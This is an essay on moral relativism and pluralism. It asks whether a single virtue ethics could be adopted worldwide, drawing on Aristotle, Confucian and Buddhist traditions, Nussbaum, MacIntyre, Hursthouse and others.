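# Moral relativism, pluralism and whether one virtue ethics can be adopted worldwide

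## The objection and what it assumes

Virtue ethics is one of three main approaches in present-day moral philosophy. It starts from good traits of character and the good life, while deontology starts from duties or rules and consequentialism starts from the results of actions. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, is the view that people should produce as much well-being as they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) illustrates the difference between the approaches with a person who obviously needs help. A utilitarian will point out that helping increases well-being, a deontologist that it obeys a moral rule such as the Golden Rule, and a virtue ethicist that it is charitable or benevolent.

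Plato and Aristotle founded virtue ethics in Greece, and Confucius and Mencius founded it in China. In the West it lost influence in the nineteenth century and revived after the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published the article "Modern Moral Philosophy" in 1958. Most of the philosophers who revived it have worked from Aristotle, which is one reason why people raised on the teachings of Confucius or the Buddha might ask whose virtues they are being asked to adopt.

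### Virtue, practical wisdom and flourishing

A virtue is an excellent and deeply settled trait of character. Honesty, for example, takes more than telling the truth and not cheating. Someone who deals fairly only because they fear getting caught lacks the virtue. An honest person treats the fact that something would be a lie as a reason in itself not to say it, prefers honest friends, raises children to be honest and is not amused by stories of clever swindles. Since a virtue involves perception and feeling as well as action, a single good deed is poor evidence of one.

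Good intentions are not enough either. A kind child may hide a painful truth from a friend who needs to hear it. The child lacks practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the trained ability to judge what to do in a particular situation. It comes with life experience, and many deontologists now accept that nobody can apply moral rules reliably without it.

The third idea is *eudaimonia*, translated as "happiness" or, better, "flourishing". People can be wrong about whether they are flourishing, much as they can be wrong about whether they are healthy. For Aristotle, acting virtuously is part of flourishing, and a life spent on pleasure or money is wasted even if the person living it feels content, so the concept is itself a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges that people with different views of human life can disagree substantively about what flourishing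 is, and that they share no outside standard for settling the disagreement. The objection from other traditions builds on this point.

### Three lists of virtues

Martha Nussbaum's *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987) goes through Aristotle's list of virtues, from courage and moderation to practical wisdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucian philosophy, Chinese* (1998) together describe the early Confucians' four central virtues and their ideal of the good human life as a whole, the *dao* or way. The Buddhist entries below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* and Hanner's *In Search of Buddhist Virtue* (2021).

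| Tradition | Central virtues | Highest good |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Courage, moderation, justice, generosity, greatness of soul, practical wisdom | *Eudaimonia*, a flourishing life |
| Early Confucians | *Ren* (humaneness), *li* (ritual propriety), *yi* (rightness), *xiao* (filial piety, or devotion to parents) | Following the *dao*, the way human beings ought to live |
| Early Buddhism | Lovingkindness, compassion, joy in the happiness of others, equanimity, moral discipline, mindfulness, faith, wisdom | *Nirvana*, freedom from suffering |

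Some of the differences go deep. Aristotle and the Confucians both thought that people acquire good character by practice, but ritual is far less important in Aristotle's account than in the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings. In the *Analects*, Confucius accepts a cheaper silk cap for ceremonies instead of the traditional linen one, but insists on bowing to the ruler before climbing the steps to the dais, because bowing at the top would be presumptuous. The second and third rows are in outright tension. Buddhist equanimity allows a person to extend lovingkindness and compassion equally to all beings, whereas *xiao* is special devotion to one's parents.

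The table simplifies the scholarship. In *Buddhist Ethics*, Keown asks whether nirvana is a state of virtue or of happiness, and how the two would be related if it is both. Scholars of China disagree about whether to call Confucius's teaching "virtue ethics".

### The argument in steps

In Nussbaum's reconstruction, a relativist notices how closely each list of virtues fits one society's history and way of life, and infers that no list could be a norm for all societies. Some leading virtue ethicists partly agree. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot and Alasdair MacIntyre both combine Aristotle's emphasis on the virtues with doubts about any objective theory of the good, and MacIntyre's relativism would have been anathema to Aristotle. The objection has three premises.

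1. Virtue ethics arose separately in Greece, China, India and elsewhere.
2. Thinkers in these traditions put different virtues at the centre and connect them with different highest goods.
3. There is no neutral way to choose between the traditions: no standard that all of them accept and that favours one list over the rest.

Critics conclude that the world could not adopt a single virtue ethics, and that adopting one would be unjust to the other traditions.

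Premise 1 supports the objection less than it seems to, because separate origins count against a shared ethics only if we also assume premise 2. If two peoples who had never met praised the same trait, their separate histories would make the agreement more impressive, since neither could have copied the other.

Premise 2 is a factual claim that can be read weakly, as saying that the traditions share many virtues but rank them differently, or strongly, as saying that their lists of virtues hardly overlap. Many peoples honour their parents, but the Confucians are unusual in how much they demand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy*. In the *Analects*, Cengzi, a student of Confucius, is close to death and asks his own students to look at his hands and feet. He has kept intact the body his parents gave him, and can at last be sure of having done that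 duty. An outsider can understand and even admire Cengzi without ranking the duty so high. This example fits the weak reading. The strong reading would need much more evidence than a table of headings.

The objection depends mostly on premise 3, which is a claim of incommensurability, the lack of a common measure. The claim has to be about standards of evaluation and not the meaning of words, because if nobody could translate *ren* or *eudaimonia*, nobody could have established premise 2.

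Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that worldwide adoption is impossible, because people take up foreign ways of life without any neutral proof that they should. Mahāyāna Buddhism began in India and is now the main form of Buddhism in China, Japan, Korea and Vietnam. No one demonstrated to the Chinese, by a standard impartial between Confucius and the Buddha, that they ought to accept it. To show that adoption is impossible, the critic has to add a fourth premise, that people can adopt another tradition's virtues only if someone can show them, by standards they already hold, that those virtues are better than their own. This looks false as a claim about human psychology. The Chinese case is a limited counterexample, since Buddhism never displaced Confucian ethics in China and changed a good deal under Daoist influence when it arrived. A more careful critic would claim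 only that no one could have conclusive reason to switch. Premise 3 does support that claim, but the claim is about whether switching is justified, not whether it is possible.

The second conclusion needs a moral premise, because three statements about history, lists and standards imply nothing about injustice. The American philosopher David Wong once proposed a suitable one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) discusses as "the justification principle". Roughly, we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Together with premise 3, this principle implies that anyone who forces Aristotle's list on a Confucian society does wrong, since no such justification could be given to its members.

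However, the principle concerns interference, so it applies to a coloniser who closes the local schools but not to a reader in Seoul who finds the *Nicomachean Ethics* persuasive. It is also a moral principle from a particular tradition (Wong took it from Kant), and a critic who uses it must think that it binds people in every tradition. This is hard to reconcile with premise 3. If no shared standard ranks the virtues, the critic must explain what shared standard makes adopting one list unjust. Each tradition may have its own reasons to accept the principle, and the full argument from injustice depends on whether it does.

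### Three kinds of relativism, and pluralism

Much of the objection's appeal comes from the word "relativism", which philosophers use for three claims. Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies differ deeply in their moral beliefs. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a society or standpoint. Wong (1998) defines it in *Moral relativism* as the denial that any one morality is the true one or better justified than all the rest. Normative relativism is the claim that we ought not to judge or interfere with people who live by other moral standards.

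Moral pluralism is a different view, which holds that there are several real goods or sound ways of life, and that they cannot all be reduced to one or fully combined. Justice can conflict with mercy, for example, and liberty with equality. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin was a pluralist in this sense, and he rejected the label "relativism" because he held that the conflicting goods are objective.

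Polygamy, a common example in this literature, shows how the four claims differ. If people in one society approve of it, people in another condemn it, and they differ in the same way over much else, then descriptive relativism is true. It does not follow that "polygamy is wrong" is true for one society and false for the other. One side may have made a mistake, for instance about how the children of such marriages fare, or perhaps neither side knows the answer. Even if the truth of the judgement does vary between societies, as metaethical relativism holds, it does not follow that the second society must leave the first alone. "People ought to be tolerant" is itself a moral judgement, so its truth would also vary, and it may be false in the second society.

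The reverse inferences also fail. Someone can believe that polygamy is wrong everywhere and still oppose interference, on the grounds that Locke or Mill gave for toleration. Metaethical relativism could be true even if every society happened to agree. A pluralist might say that polygamous and monogamous households each realise a good that the other cannot. That is a claim about what is good for human beings anywhere, and disagreement between two societies does nothing by itself to establish it.

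The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism cites studies in which people who accept relativism tend to be somewhat more tolerant. This correlation may explain why the step from "they differ" to "leave them be" feels natural, but it does not make the step valid.

Premise 2 of the objection is descriptive relativism applied to virtues. Premise 3 is the usual step from descriptive to metaethical relativism, and the charge of injustice is close to normative relativism. A critic may accept descriptive relativism without accepting the other two. There are also intermediate positions, of which Wong's is the best developed. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) defends a "bounded plurality" of true moralities, all of which must serve certain functions, such as promoting cooperation. In *Relativism and pluralism in moral epistemology*, Wong (2018) contrasts this modest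 relativism with the extreme view that any morality is as true as any other. If Wong is right, premise 3 is partly false, because we would have grounds to reject some lists of virtues, though several would remain acceptable.

### Two quick replies

One reply is that where a belief arose does not settle whether it is true. A child learns that seven eights are fifty-six in a particular school and language, but it would be true anywhere. Philosophy Now's *Moral Relativism and Cultural Chauvinism* argues that even if upbringing and culture wholly produced our moral beliefs, it would remain an open question whether those beliefs are justified.

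This is correct, and it rules out drawing a conclusion about truth from premise 1 alone, but it does not answer the argument that Philosophy Now quotes from the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie. Mackie thought that differences between moral codes are easier to explain if the codes "reflect ways of life" than if they are perceptions, most of them badly distorted, of objective values. If Greeks would have admired greatness of soul, and Confucians *li*, whatever the truth about virtue, then their admiration is weak evidence of that truth. This problem does not arise for the multiplication table, since children in Athens and Beijing learn the same one. So the reply from origins shows that a local list of virtues might be correct, but gives no reason to think that any such list is.

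The other quick reply is that rival theories face the same objection. Kant wrote in eighteenth-century Prussia, and Bentham and Mill in England. If local origin and cultural disagreement rule out a worldwide virtue ethics, they also rule out worldwide Kantian and utilitarian ethics. Philosophers call this the "partners in guilt" reply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics calls it *tu quoque* or "partners in crime". The entry adds that cultures differ less over which traits are virtues than over rules of conduct, and that they also differ over what happiness is, which is a difficulty for utilitarians.

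A Kantian will object that the comparison is unfair, because Kant claimed to derive the basic moral principle from reason alone, and if the derivation works, it doesn't matter where the principle originated. Virtues look more local because they are described so concretely, as in Aristotle's portrait of the great-souled man. Rebecca Stangl concludes that descriptive relativism poses no special challenge to virtue ethics. But Stangl also concludes that modern Aristotelians' attempt to ground the virtues in human nature gives it no special help, which rules out the bolder reply, made by Nussbaum and others, that virtue ethics handles cultural difference better than its rivals do.

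Even where the partners-in-guilt reply succeeds, it shows only that three theories share the problem, which remains unsolved. A thoroughgoing critic can accept this and conclude that no ethical theory is fit for worldwide adoption. The reply works best against critics who want to replace virtue ethics with universal rules.

### What "worldwide adoption" might mean

Both conclusions depend on what the world would be adopting, and there are at least four possibilities.

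Agreement on content is the most demanding kind. It requires different traditions to accept the same virtues, described in the same detail. Aristotelians, Confucians and Buddhists would all have to agree, for example, on how much a grown child owes a parent. Premise 2 counts directly against this kind of agreement, which most critics seem to have in mind.

Agreement on structure requires much less. Traditions share an account of what virtues are and how people acquire them, but not a list of virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Chinese and Western thought reports Jiyuan Yu's case for such a parallel: Aristotle begins from *eudaimonia* and Confucius from the *dao*, and each then turns to virtue. Both also leave much to judgement in particular cases, which Aristotle called practical wisdom and the Confucians connected with *yi*. All of this is compatible with premise 2.

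People in different traditions can agree on a vocabulary for discussing virtue while still disagreeing about virtue itself. Aaron Stalnaker's "bridge concepts" are an example. Stalnaker compares the Christian Augustine with the Confucian Xunzi using two such concepts, human nature and spiritual exercises, which are broad enough to apply to both thinkers without implying that they agree.

Agreement on conclusions means that traditions accept the same practical norms, each for its own reasons. A liberal may protect dissenters because every individual has worth independent of the community. A Confucian may protect them because a community will go wrong if nobody dares to correct its ruler; Xunzi already wanted subordinates to speak freely to their superiors. The two may disagree once a dissenter seriously threatens the community, because the liberal still has a reason to protect the dissenter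 and the Confucian may not.

The world would share one virtue ethics in the full sense only if people agreed on its content. Agreement on conclusions hardly counts as virtue ethics, since a Kantian could accept the same norms. The charge of injustice is weaker when less agreement is demanded, because a Confucian who accepts a norm for Confucian reasons can remain a Confucian. But some of the charge remains even if the agreement covers only structure or vocabulary. Roger Ames and Robert Neville, critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Chinese ethics, object to using the word "virtue" for what the Confucians taught, apparently because they think it suggests a trait that a person could have in isolation from everyone else. If they are right, accepting even a shared vocabulary would require Confucians to concede something.

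## Pride, humility and Nussbaum's case for shared virtues

Western writers have never agreed on a list of virtues either, and one of their sharpest disagreements is about how people should regard their own worth. In Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle praises greatness of soul (*megalopsuchia*, often translated "magnanimity"), the virtue of someone who deserves great things and knows it. The great-souled man walks slowly and speaks in a deep voice. He cares about honour, but even great honours from good people please him only moderately, because no honour is equal to perfect virtue. He likes to do favours and is ashamed to receive them, because the giver is the superior. If he accepts one, he repays it with a larger one, so that the original giver is in his debt.

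Prideful people claim more than they deserve, and unduly humble people claim less. Aristotle thinks undue humility is more common and worse, because people who underrate themselves hold back from noble actions. The New Testament, however, praises humility as a virtue. Many Christians would find Aristotle's great-souled man insufferable, and relativists like to cite him as evidence that Aristotle's list of virtues merely describes the Greek gentleman.

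### Five Western lists

MacIntyre (1981), in *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from *After Virtue*, compares five Western lists of virtues and finds that they conflict in several ways. Some contain different items. Homer's heroes count physical strength as an excellence. Aristotle ranks friendship and practical wisdom highly, and reserves some important virtues for the rich. The New Testament includes faith, hope and love, which are not on Aristotle's list, and its virtues are open to slaves.

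In her novels, Jane Austen disagrees with Aristotle about which virtues are genuine. Aristotle describes a nameless virtue of being agreeable in company, which Austen considers a counterfeit of amiability because real amiability requires affection for people. Benjamin Franklin adds cleanliness, silence and industry to the virtues, and approves of the drive to acquire, which most ancient Greeks considered a vice. He also redefines familiar virtues. His maxim for chastity is to have sex rarely except for health or offspring, which is not what earlier writers meant by the word.

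MacIntyre finds at least three theories of virtue behind the lists. For Homer, a virtue is a quality that enables people to fill their social role, above all the role of warrior king. For Aristotle and the New Testament, it is a quality that helps people reach the proper human end, whether natural or supernatural. For Franklin, it is a quality that is useful for success on earth and in heaven. MacIntyre asks whether these theories describe one thing or three different things that share a name.

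Disagreement this deep does not rule out a shared virtue ethics, in the West or worldwide, because Thomas Aquinas built a single system out of Aristotle and the New Testament in the thirteenth century. MacIntyre thinks Aquinas could do this because the two share a structure, in which the virtues are part of the good life that they lead to. This shared structure helped to produce a good deal of agreement on content.

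MacIntyre also has a positive proposal, based on what he calls practices. A practice is a complex cooperative activity, such as chess, farming or physics, with its own standards of excellence and "internal" goods, which people can get only by taking part. He imagines paying a child in candy to play chess. A child who wants only the candy has no reason not to cheat, but cheating defeats the purpose once the child wants what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill. People can't get the internal goods of a practice unless they give others their due, take risks and listen honestly to criticism. Justice, courage and truthfulness are therefore virtues wherever there are practices.

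Societies can still have different codes for the same virtue. Lutheran pietists taught their children, including Kant, to tell the truth to everybody at all times. Traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell it to strangers, who they believed might use it for witchcraft against the family. Many people now learn to lie to a great-aunt about her new hat. MacIntyre thinks the people who follow each of these codes acknowledge truthfulness as a virtue.

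Many read MacIntyre as a relativist, so this is a substantial concession to the other side, although his later work on Confucians and Aristotelians raises the further worry that they share no standard for settling disputes. The argument from practices also yields only three virtues and perhaps a few more. It shows that a practice needs these virtues, but not that every participant does, since a vicious violinist can rely on others' virtues. Nor does it decide between greatness of soul and humility. A beginner at chess or music has to accept correction from people who know better, but Aristotle's great-souled man could presumably do that and still think himself worthy of great things.

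### Spheres of life, thin accounts and thick accounts

Nussbaum approaches the same problem through the situations that call for virtue. She argues against the drift towards relativism she sees in Foot, MacIntyre and the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Her reasons are also political, because if virtues were only local, critics of slavery, religious intolerance or the treatment of women would have to get their arguments from Kant or the utilitarians. Aristotle saw no such difficulty and often criticised customs, including those of his own city, for neglecting or hindering some virtue.

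Aristotle says that many of the virtues and vices he discusses have no name, and he makes up names for them. This suggests that he was doing more than recording what Athenians admired, since a record of local opinion would have started from the words people already used. According to Nussbaum, he starts instead from spheres of life in which more or less every human being has to make choices. People can't avoid having some attitude to their own death, to food and sex, or to insults.

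A thin account of a virtue specifies only its sphere and that the virtue is the settled disposition to choose and respond well in it, whatever that turns out to involve. A thick account describes in detail what choosing well is. The table shows five of Nussbaum's eleven spheres, with answers that Aristotle or later writers contrasted with Aristotle's own.

| Sphere | Aristotle's name for the virtue | A rival answer |
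|---|---|---|
| Fear of serious harm, especially death | Courage | The older Greek idea that courage is a matter of waving swords about |
| Bodily appetites | Moderation | Plato's asceticism |
| Distribution of limited resources | Justice | The older customs of Greek cities |
| Slights and injuries | Mildness of temper | The quick anger of Greek ideals of manliness |
| One's own worth | Greatness of soul | Christian humility |

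The idea comes from Aristotle's account of how words get their meaning. People hear a noise in the clouds and call it "thunder" before anyone knows what it is. At that stage the word means only "that noise in the clouds, whatever it is". The story that Zeus makes the noise and the scientific explanation are then rival theories of the same thing, and the Zeus story is false. Nussbaum thinks ethical words work the same way. She quotes the early Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that people would not have known the name of justice without certain experiences, presumably of harm, deprivation and inequality. A word for justice refers to the right way of dealing with such things, and people can then argue about what the right way is.

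This also explains why some parts of life have no virtue of their own. Virtues belong to areas where people have to choose and can easily choose badly. Aristotle recognises no virtue of listening to pleasant sounds, and he thinks gods, who lack human limits, do not need justice.

If Nussbaum is right, different lists of virtues are rival accounts of the same thing, as different theories of thunder are. A relativist can still say that a society gives a bad or unusual answer about how to handle anger, but not that it has nothing corresponding to the virtue, because its members get angry and do something about it. Ethical progress is then possible, because one answer can improve on another. Aristotle mentions a law in Cyme under which a court had to convict a man of murder if the prosecutor produced enough of the prosecutor's own relatives as witnesses. He called such customs stupid, and thought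 that people in general seek the good and not the way of their ancestors.

So far the traditions agree only on vocabulary. To agree on content, they would have to reach the same thick accounts of the virtues, and Nussbaum needs further argument for that.

### Pride and humility as rival answers

The great-souled man is a hard case for the method because Aristotle's name for the virtue, "greatness of soul", favours one side of the dispute by implying that one ought to think of oneself as great. Nussbaum therefore looks for a neutral label, such as the proper attitude to one's own worth. Aristotle's thick account is that good people should recognise how much they deserve and claim it, while the Christian account is that people should recognise that they are low, frail and sinful. Both accounts answer a question that a person in either society could ask.

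Aristotle and Christians have more in common here than the words "pride" and "humility" suggest. For Aristotle, unduly humble people are mistaken about themselves, because they deserve more than they think. He calls someone who deserves little and knows it temperate, not unduly humble. Most Christians consider humility accurate, because they think human beings really are small compared with God. Both sides can therefore agree that people should judge their own worth correctly, but they disagree about what human worth consists in and whether there is a God to compare it with.

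Nussbaum points out that the Stoics adopted the term "greatness of soul" and linked it to indifference to wealth and the body, and that Christian writers then adapted the Stoic version. Aquinas kept both greatness of soul and humility as virtues. He held that people may think highly of themselves for their gifts from God and little of themselves for their own defects. DeYoung, in *Aquinas's Virtues of Acknowledged Dependence*, argues that by making dependence on God fundamental to greatness of soul, Aquinas clarifies the difference between humility, a virtue, and pusillanimity, the vice of shrinking from great things of which one is capable. DeYoung also argues that only the Christian version frees people from a damaging dependence on the opinions of others. Aristotle would have recognised this dependence as a problem, since he wanted the great-souled man to despise praise from the wrong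 people. DeYoung is therefore arguing that one thick account does better than another by a standard both sides accept.

However, an atheist cannot accept Aquinas's solution as it stands. The dispute about pride depends partly on a dispute about theology, which the method offers no way to settle. Nussbaum seems aware of this. She writes that ruling out views of human worth based on original sin would be "moral work of enormous significance", but she does not attempt it.

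In *Virtue ethics from a global perspective*, Hinman distinguishes the object of a virtue, the virtue itself and the actions that express it. He offers this scheme as a middle way between absolutism and relativism, and it helps show where two accounts of a virtue differ. Respect is one of his main examples. If people in one society show respect by bowing and people in another by shaking hands, they differ only in their actions, and a visitor can easily learn the other custom. If one society reserves respect for elders while another extends it to everyone, they differ about its object, and the disagreement is moral.

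The Pietist and Bantu codes differ in this deeper way, since they disagree about who is owed the truth. Greatness of soul and humility both concern one's own worth and still conflict, so the disagreement must be about the virtue itself. The philosopher Christine Swanton's more detailed scheme, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analyses a virtue into its field, the features of the field it responds to, the way it responds, and its target. In these terms, Aristotle and the Christians share a field, but the features that matter are a person's merits for Aristotle and a person's dependence on God for the Christians. Neither scheme shows who is right, but both help separate small differences from large ones, which critics and defenders of a shared ethics tend to treat as equal.

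### Nussbaum's objections to her own view

Nussbaum raises three objections to her own argument. One is that a shared problem need not have a single solution. With thunder, the noise people hear is the thing they want to define, so every theory has to fit it. With courage, people share only the circumstances, such as the prospect of death, and these don't guarantee that there is one right response. It is also less clear that different societies want a common answer, since each may simply be describing its own way of life.

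Nussbaum concedes much of this. Debate might eliminate many accounts of a virtue and still leave a "(probably small) plurality of acceptable accounts". In other cases there may be one general account that people fill in differently. For example, friends in modern England have different habits of visiting from friends in ancient Athens, but in both places friends can enjoy each other's company and wish each other well. Nussbaum adds that sensitivity to context is not relativism. The right decision for a navigator depends on the weather, but it is right from anyone's point of view. She also treats all her general accounts as provisional, so people can revise them in light of new circumstances. On what societies want, she replies that people who disagree about how to live usually defend their choices as good, not merely as their own.

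Nussbaum says the surviving accounts will "probably" be few, but she gives no argument for this. The law of Cyme, her standard example of a view that debate would eliminate, has no defenders today. Eliminating either Aristotle's or the Christian view of self-worth would be far harder. If both survive, Nussbaum's position is not far from Wong's bounded plurality of true moralities, although she presents it as a defence of objectivity. The critic's charge of injustice is also somewhat stronger in that case, because nobody would have good grounds for asking Christians to give up humility or Aristotelians to adopt it.

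The objection Nussbaum considers most serious is that culture shapes people's experiences as well as their responses to them. Fear of death, for example, depends on what people believe death is. The French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault found that the Greeks treated sexual desire much like hunger and thirst, as an appetite to master, and did not think a partner's sex mattered much in judging an act. Because the Greeks divided up sexual experience differently, modern arguments about homosexuality do not simply continue a Greek debate. The Stoics even claimed that infants learn to regard pain as bad from the adults who rush to comfort them. If people have no common experiences, there are no spheres of experience for Nussbaum's method to start from.

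Nussbaum accepts that there is no "innocent eye", no way of seeing human life that culture has left untouched. She denies that this makes every interpretation as good as every other. Critics can use standards from within human life, often from the very society they are criticising, provided that they first try to understand how its beliefs fit together. She also thinks that relativists underestimate how much people share. Modern audiences find the ideas of death and womanhood in Sophocles' *Antigone* strange, and the play still moves them. People from different countries can sit down and discuss hunger as a common problem. In place of raw experiences she offers eight features of human life as starting points for debate:

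- mortality
- the body
- pleasure and pain
- the capacity to know and understand
- practical reason, or planning one's life
- early infancy
- affiliation with other people
- humour

The reply works best for the body. People everywhere need roughly the same nutrients, so we can criticise the situation of those who have been deprived for so long that they no longer want more. Nussbaum rejects the Stoic story about infants as highly implausible. Elsewhere her evidence is thinner. It consists largely of anecdotes and her own experience of international discussion, and later surveys of virtues across many societies are a better test. The sphere in which pride and humility compete is not among the eight features. One can connect it with affiliation or practical reason, but a person's worth is much less definite than a person's need for protein, and we would expect culture to matter most there.

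The third objection is that people might abolish some of the spheres. Aristotle complained that abolishing private property would leave a city's citizens no chance to be generous. A critic can conclude that generosity is a response to one economic arrangement rather than a universal virtue. Karl Marx also expected communism to remove the need for "bourgeois" justice. On this view, an ethics that treats such virtues as permanent discourages people from changing the conditions that make them necessary.

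In reply, Nussbaum tries to separate the conditions that make a life human from those that merely happen to hold. Mortality seems essential, because an immortal being would have such different values that its good would not be ours. Dependence on food and on other people also seems essential, as do reasoning and some kind of sociability. But Nussbaum grants that people could live without private property, so whether generosity with one's own possessions belongs on the list remains an open question. She doubts that the same is true of justice and courage, and complains that Marx never described life under communism in enough detail for anyone to tell. She also warns that abolishing a problem usually means losing something valuable too, as people without property would lose the freedom to give it away.

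This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the list of spheres part of the debate. Anyone proposing a worldwide ethics could not take Aristotle's eleven spheres as given and ask people from other traditions only to specify the virtue in each.

### A test on friendship

Nussbaum says little about how a debate over a particular virtue would go. In *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue*, Friedman (2021) attempts such a debate about friendship, which exists almost everywhere but varies a great deal.

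The first difficulty is with the thin account. The obvious sphere for friendship is association with other people, but Aristotle puts several virtues there, including friendliness and wit, and discusses friendship separately. His best kind of friendship requires both friends to have all the other virtues, so it seems too large for a single sphere. It is also very rare, which makes it an odd choice for the single right way to deal with other people. Friedman concludes that there may be no single thin account of virtue in this sphere. She treats the best friendship as the highest of several social virtues, a partnership that goes beyond basic needs and draws on the best in both friends.

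In Aristotle's thick account, such friends share a life, are equal and similar in goodness, and wish each other well for the other's own sake. They enjoy the friendship partly because good people can see their own activity more easily in a friend than in themselves. This account leaves little room for erotic longing, which Aristotle associates with need and a wish to possess the other person. He thinks lovers become friends of the best kind only as desire fades.

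Friedman draws her rival account from the modern ideal of marriage as companionship. In her version, two people who are equal but deeply different love each other for good qualities they themselves lack, and this longing spurs both to improve. She suggests that Aristotle might have made room for this if he had lived in a society that let women develop their abilities. She then considers the Aristotelian objection that partners who complement each other may grow complacent, each leaving the other to supply what is missing, or may withdraw into a small world of their own. Friedman answers that they can avoid this if they love each other for their virtues and expect to keep learning, but she admits that the wish for unconditional acceptance works against this.

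The exchange shows that the method can produce real criticism in both directions, but it is a weak test of whether the method works across cultures, as Friedman acknowledges. She describes her critique as coming, in some sense, from within Aristotle's own tradition, and her ideal as belonging to a part of contemporary liberal society. That ideal assumes that women and men have equal opportunities and marry without pressure from their families, and she cites the historian Alan Macfarlane's finding that marriage as companionship is unusual among the world's societies. Even her thin account may favour one side, since a Confucian who puts devotion to parents at the centre of life might deny that the highest form of association is a partnership between equals.

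### Can a thin virtue guide action?

Even if people in every tradition accepted the thin accounts, these might still be too empty to be useful. Duclos, in *Virtue Ethics and Action Guidance*, makes this objection to Rosalind Hursthouse, one of the leading modern Aristotelians. Hursthouse holds that an action is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances, and that the virtues are the traits people need to flourish. She appeals to human nature to identify these traits without relying on the opinions of one culture.

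Her naturalism begins from the way we evaluate other living things. A good tree has roots that draw water well. Human beings are more complicated, and Hursthouse evaluates them in five respects: their parts, their operations (such as the working of the kidneys), their actions, their emotions and desires, and their reasons. A human being is good in these respects to the extent that they serve four ends:

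1. the survival of the individual
2. the continuance of the species
3. characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain
4. the good functioning of the social group

Moral virtue concerns how well a person's actions, emotions, desires and reasons serve these ends. Healthy teeth also serve some of them but have nothing to do with morality.

Duclos objects that human beings, unlike cats and trees, have no characteristic way of living. Some people live alone, some with relatives and some in communes, and our characteristic trait is that we decide how to live. He also thinks the four ends have too little content, since nobody flourishes merely by surviving, and enjoyment, pain and social life mean different things in different places. For example, a young man of the Crow, a Native American people, would spend several days alone in the wilderness without food, waiting for the Great Spirit to reach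 him in a dream. Americans today would call that child abuse, although they let their children get hurt playing football, which the Crow would have thought pointless pain.

Duclos argues that a virtue defined without any such local detail no longer tells people what to do. He compares it to a guide on Mount Everest whose only advice is to make smart choices. Good guidance has to narrow down the options, though it need not be a recipe and can't guarantee success. Courage gave the nineteenth-century Crow this kind of guidance. A brave man stole an enemy's horse, or planted a ceremonial stick on the battlefield and defended the spot with his life. After the US government moved the Crow to a reservation, stealing a horse was merely a crime, and "do the courageous thing" no longer told a Crow man anything useful. Duclos takes this history from the philosopher Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope*.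 He concludes that Hursthouse must either give the virtues enough cultural content to guide action, which opens them to the charge of relativism, or accept that they guide nobody.

A defender can reply that words for virtues, and especially for vices, give more guidance than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Hursthouse's "v-rules", such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable", and observes that there are far more words for vices than for virtues. Someone who avoids doing anything feckless, vindictive, grasping or disloyal rules out many actions. Such rules help, but less across cultures than within one. Confucius thought it presumptuous to bow to a ruler at the top of the steps, and a foreigner told only not to be presumptuous would not know where to bow.

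A better reply is that guidance can depend on local facts without being relative. Duclos himself notes that an act that is courageous for a trained soldier may be rash for a blind man of seventy. He does not infer that there are two virtues of courage, or that neither person can be wrong about what it requires. Perhaps a culture is one more circumstance that a practically wise person considers, as Nussbaum's navigator considers the weather. Duclos would answer that culture also determines which projects are worth a risk. The Crow admired horse-stealing because of what horses and war meant to them. The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can assess a society's projects from outside. On that question, Nussbaum's claim that some customs are simply unjust matters more than Hursthouse's four ends.

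The Crow example also supports the defender in one way. A man who understood courage only as horse-stealing and fighting had no guidance once these had lost their point. He had to think of courage as something that horse-stealing had once expressed, which is close to a thin account, to find out what it required on the reservation. But Lear credits the Crow's survival to a new virtue, a kind of hope, and according to Duclos this hope could guide them only because it drew on Crow traditions. People therefore seem to need both accounts, the thin one to revise a tradition and the thick one to act.

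Finally, a defender can say that Duclos expects too much of Hursthouse's naturalism when he presents it as a way to ground the virtues in facts independent of culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hursthouse and other neo-Aristotelians aim for something between a scientific proof and a rationalisation of their own values. Facts about what kind of animal we are limit what can count as flourishing, much as they do for elephants. Human beings are social animals with some natural impulse to cooperate, so a completely selfish life is a poor candidate. Defenders of this modest naturalism can use words like "honest" and "cruel" with their usual content, so it largely escapes the complaint about guidance. But it is less help against relativism, because it excludes only some ways of life on grounds that any tradition could examine, and beyond that it relies on an ethical outlook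 that a Confucian or a Buddhist may not share.

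## Can Confucian and Aristotelian virtues be compared?

Confucians and Aristotelians start from different ethical outlooks, and MacIntyre once hoped to find a standard for choosing between them. In a 1991 article, "Incommensurability, Truth, and the Conversation Between Confucians and Aristotelians About the Virtues", he explained why he had given up. The article defends something close to the objection's third premise, that there is no neutral way to choose between traditions. Many philosophers who read Confucius as a virtue ethicist have treated the article as a threat to their work.

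### No neutral description

MacIntyre accepts that Aristotelians and Confucians agree about some virtues, and that each side can recognise the other as discussing the same subject. At a more detailed level of description, however, each tradition uses its own concepts, and anyone who applies one set has to treat the other as empty, as Silius explains in *Neo-Aristotelian Confucianism?* (2013). The traditions also have their own standards for what counts as a good argument.

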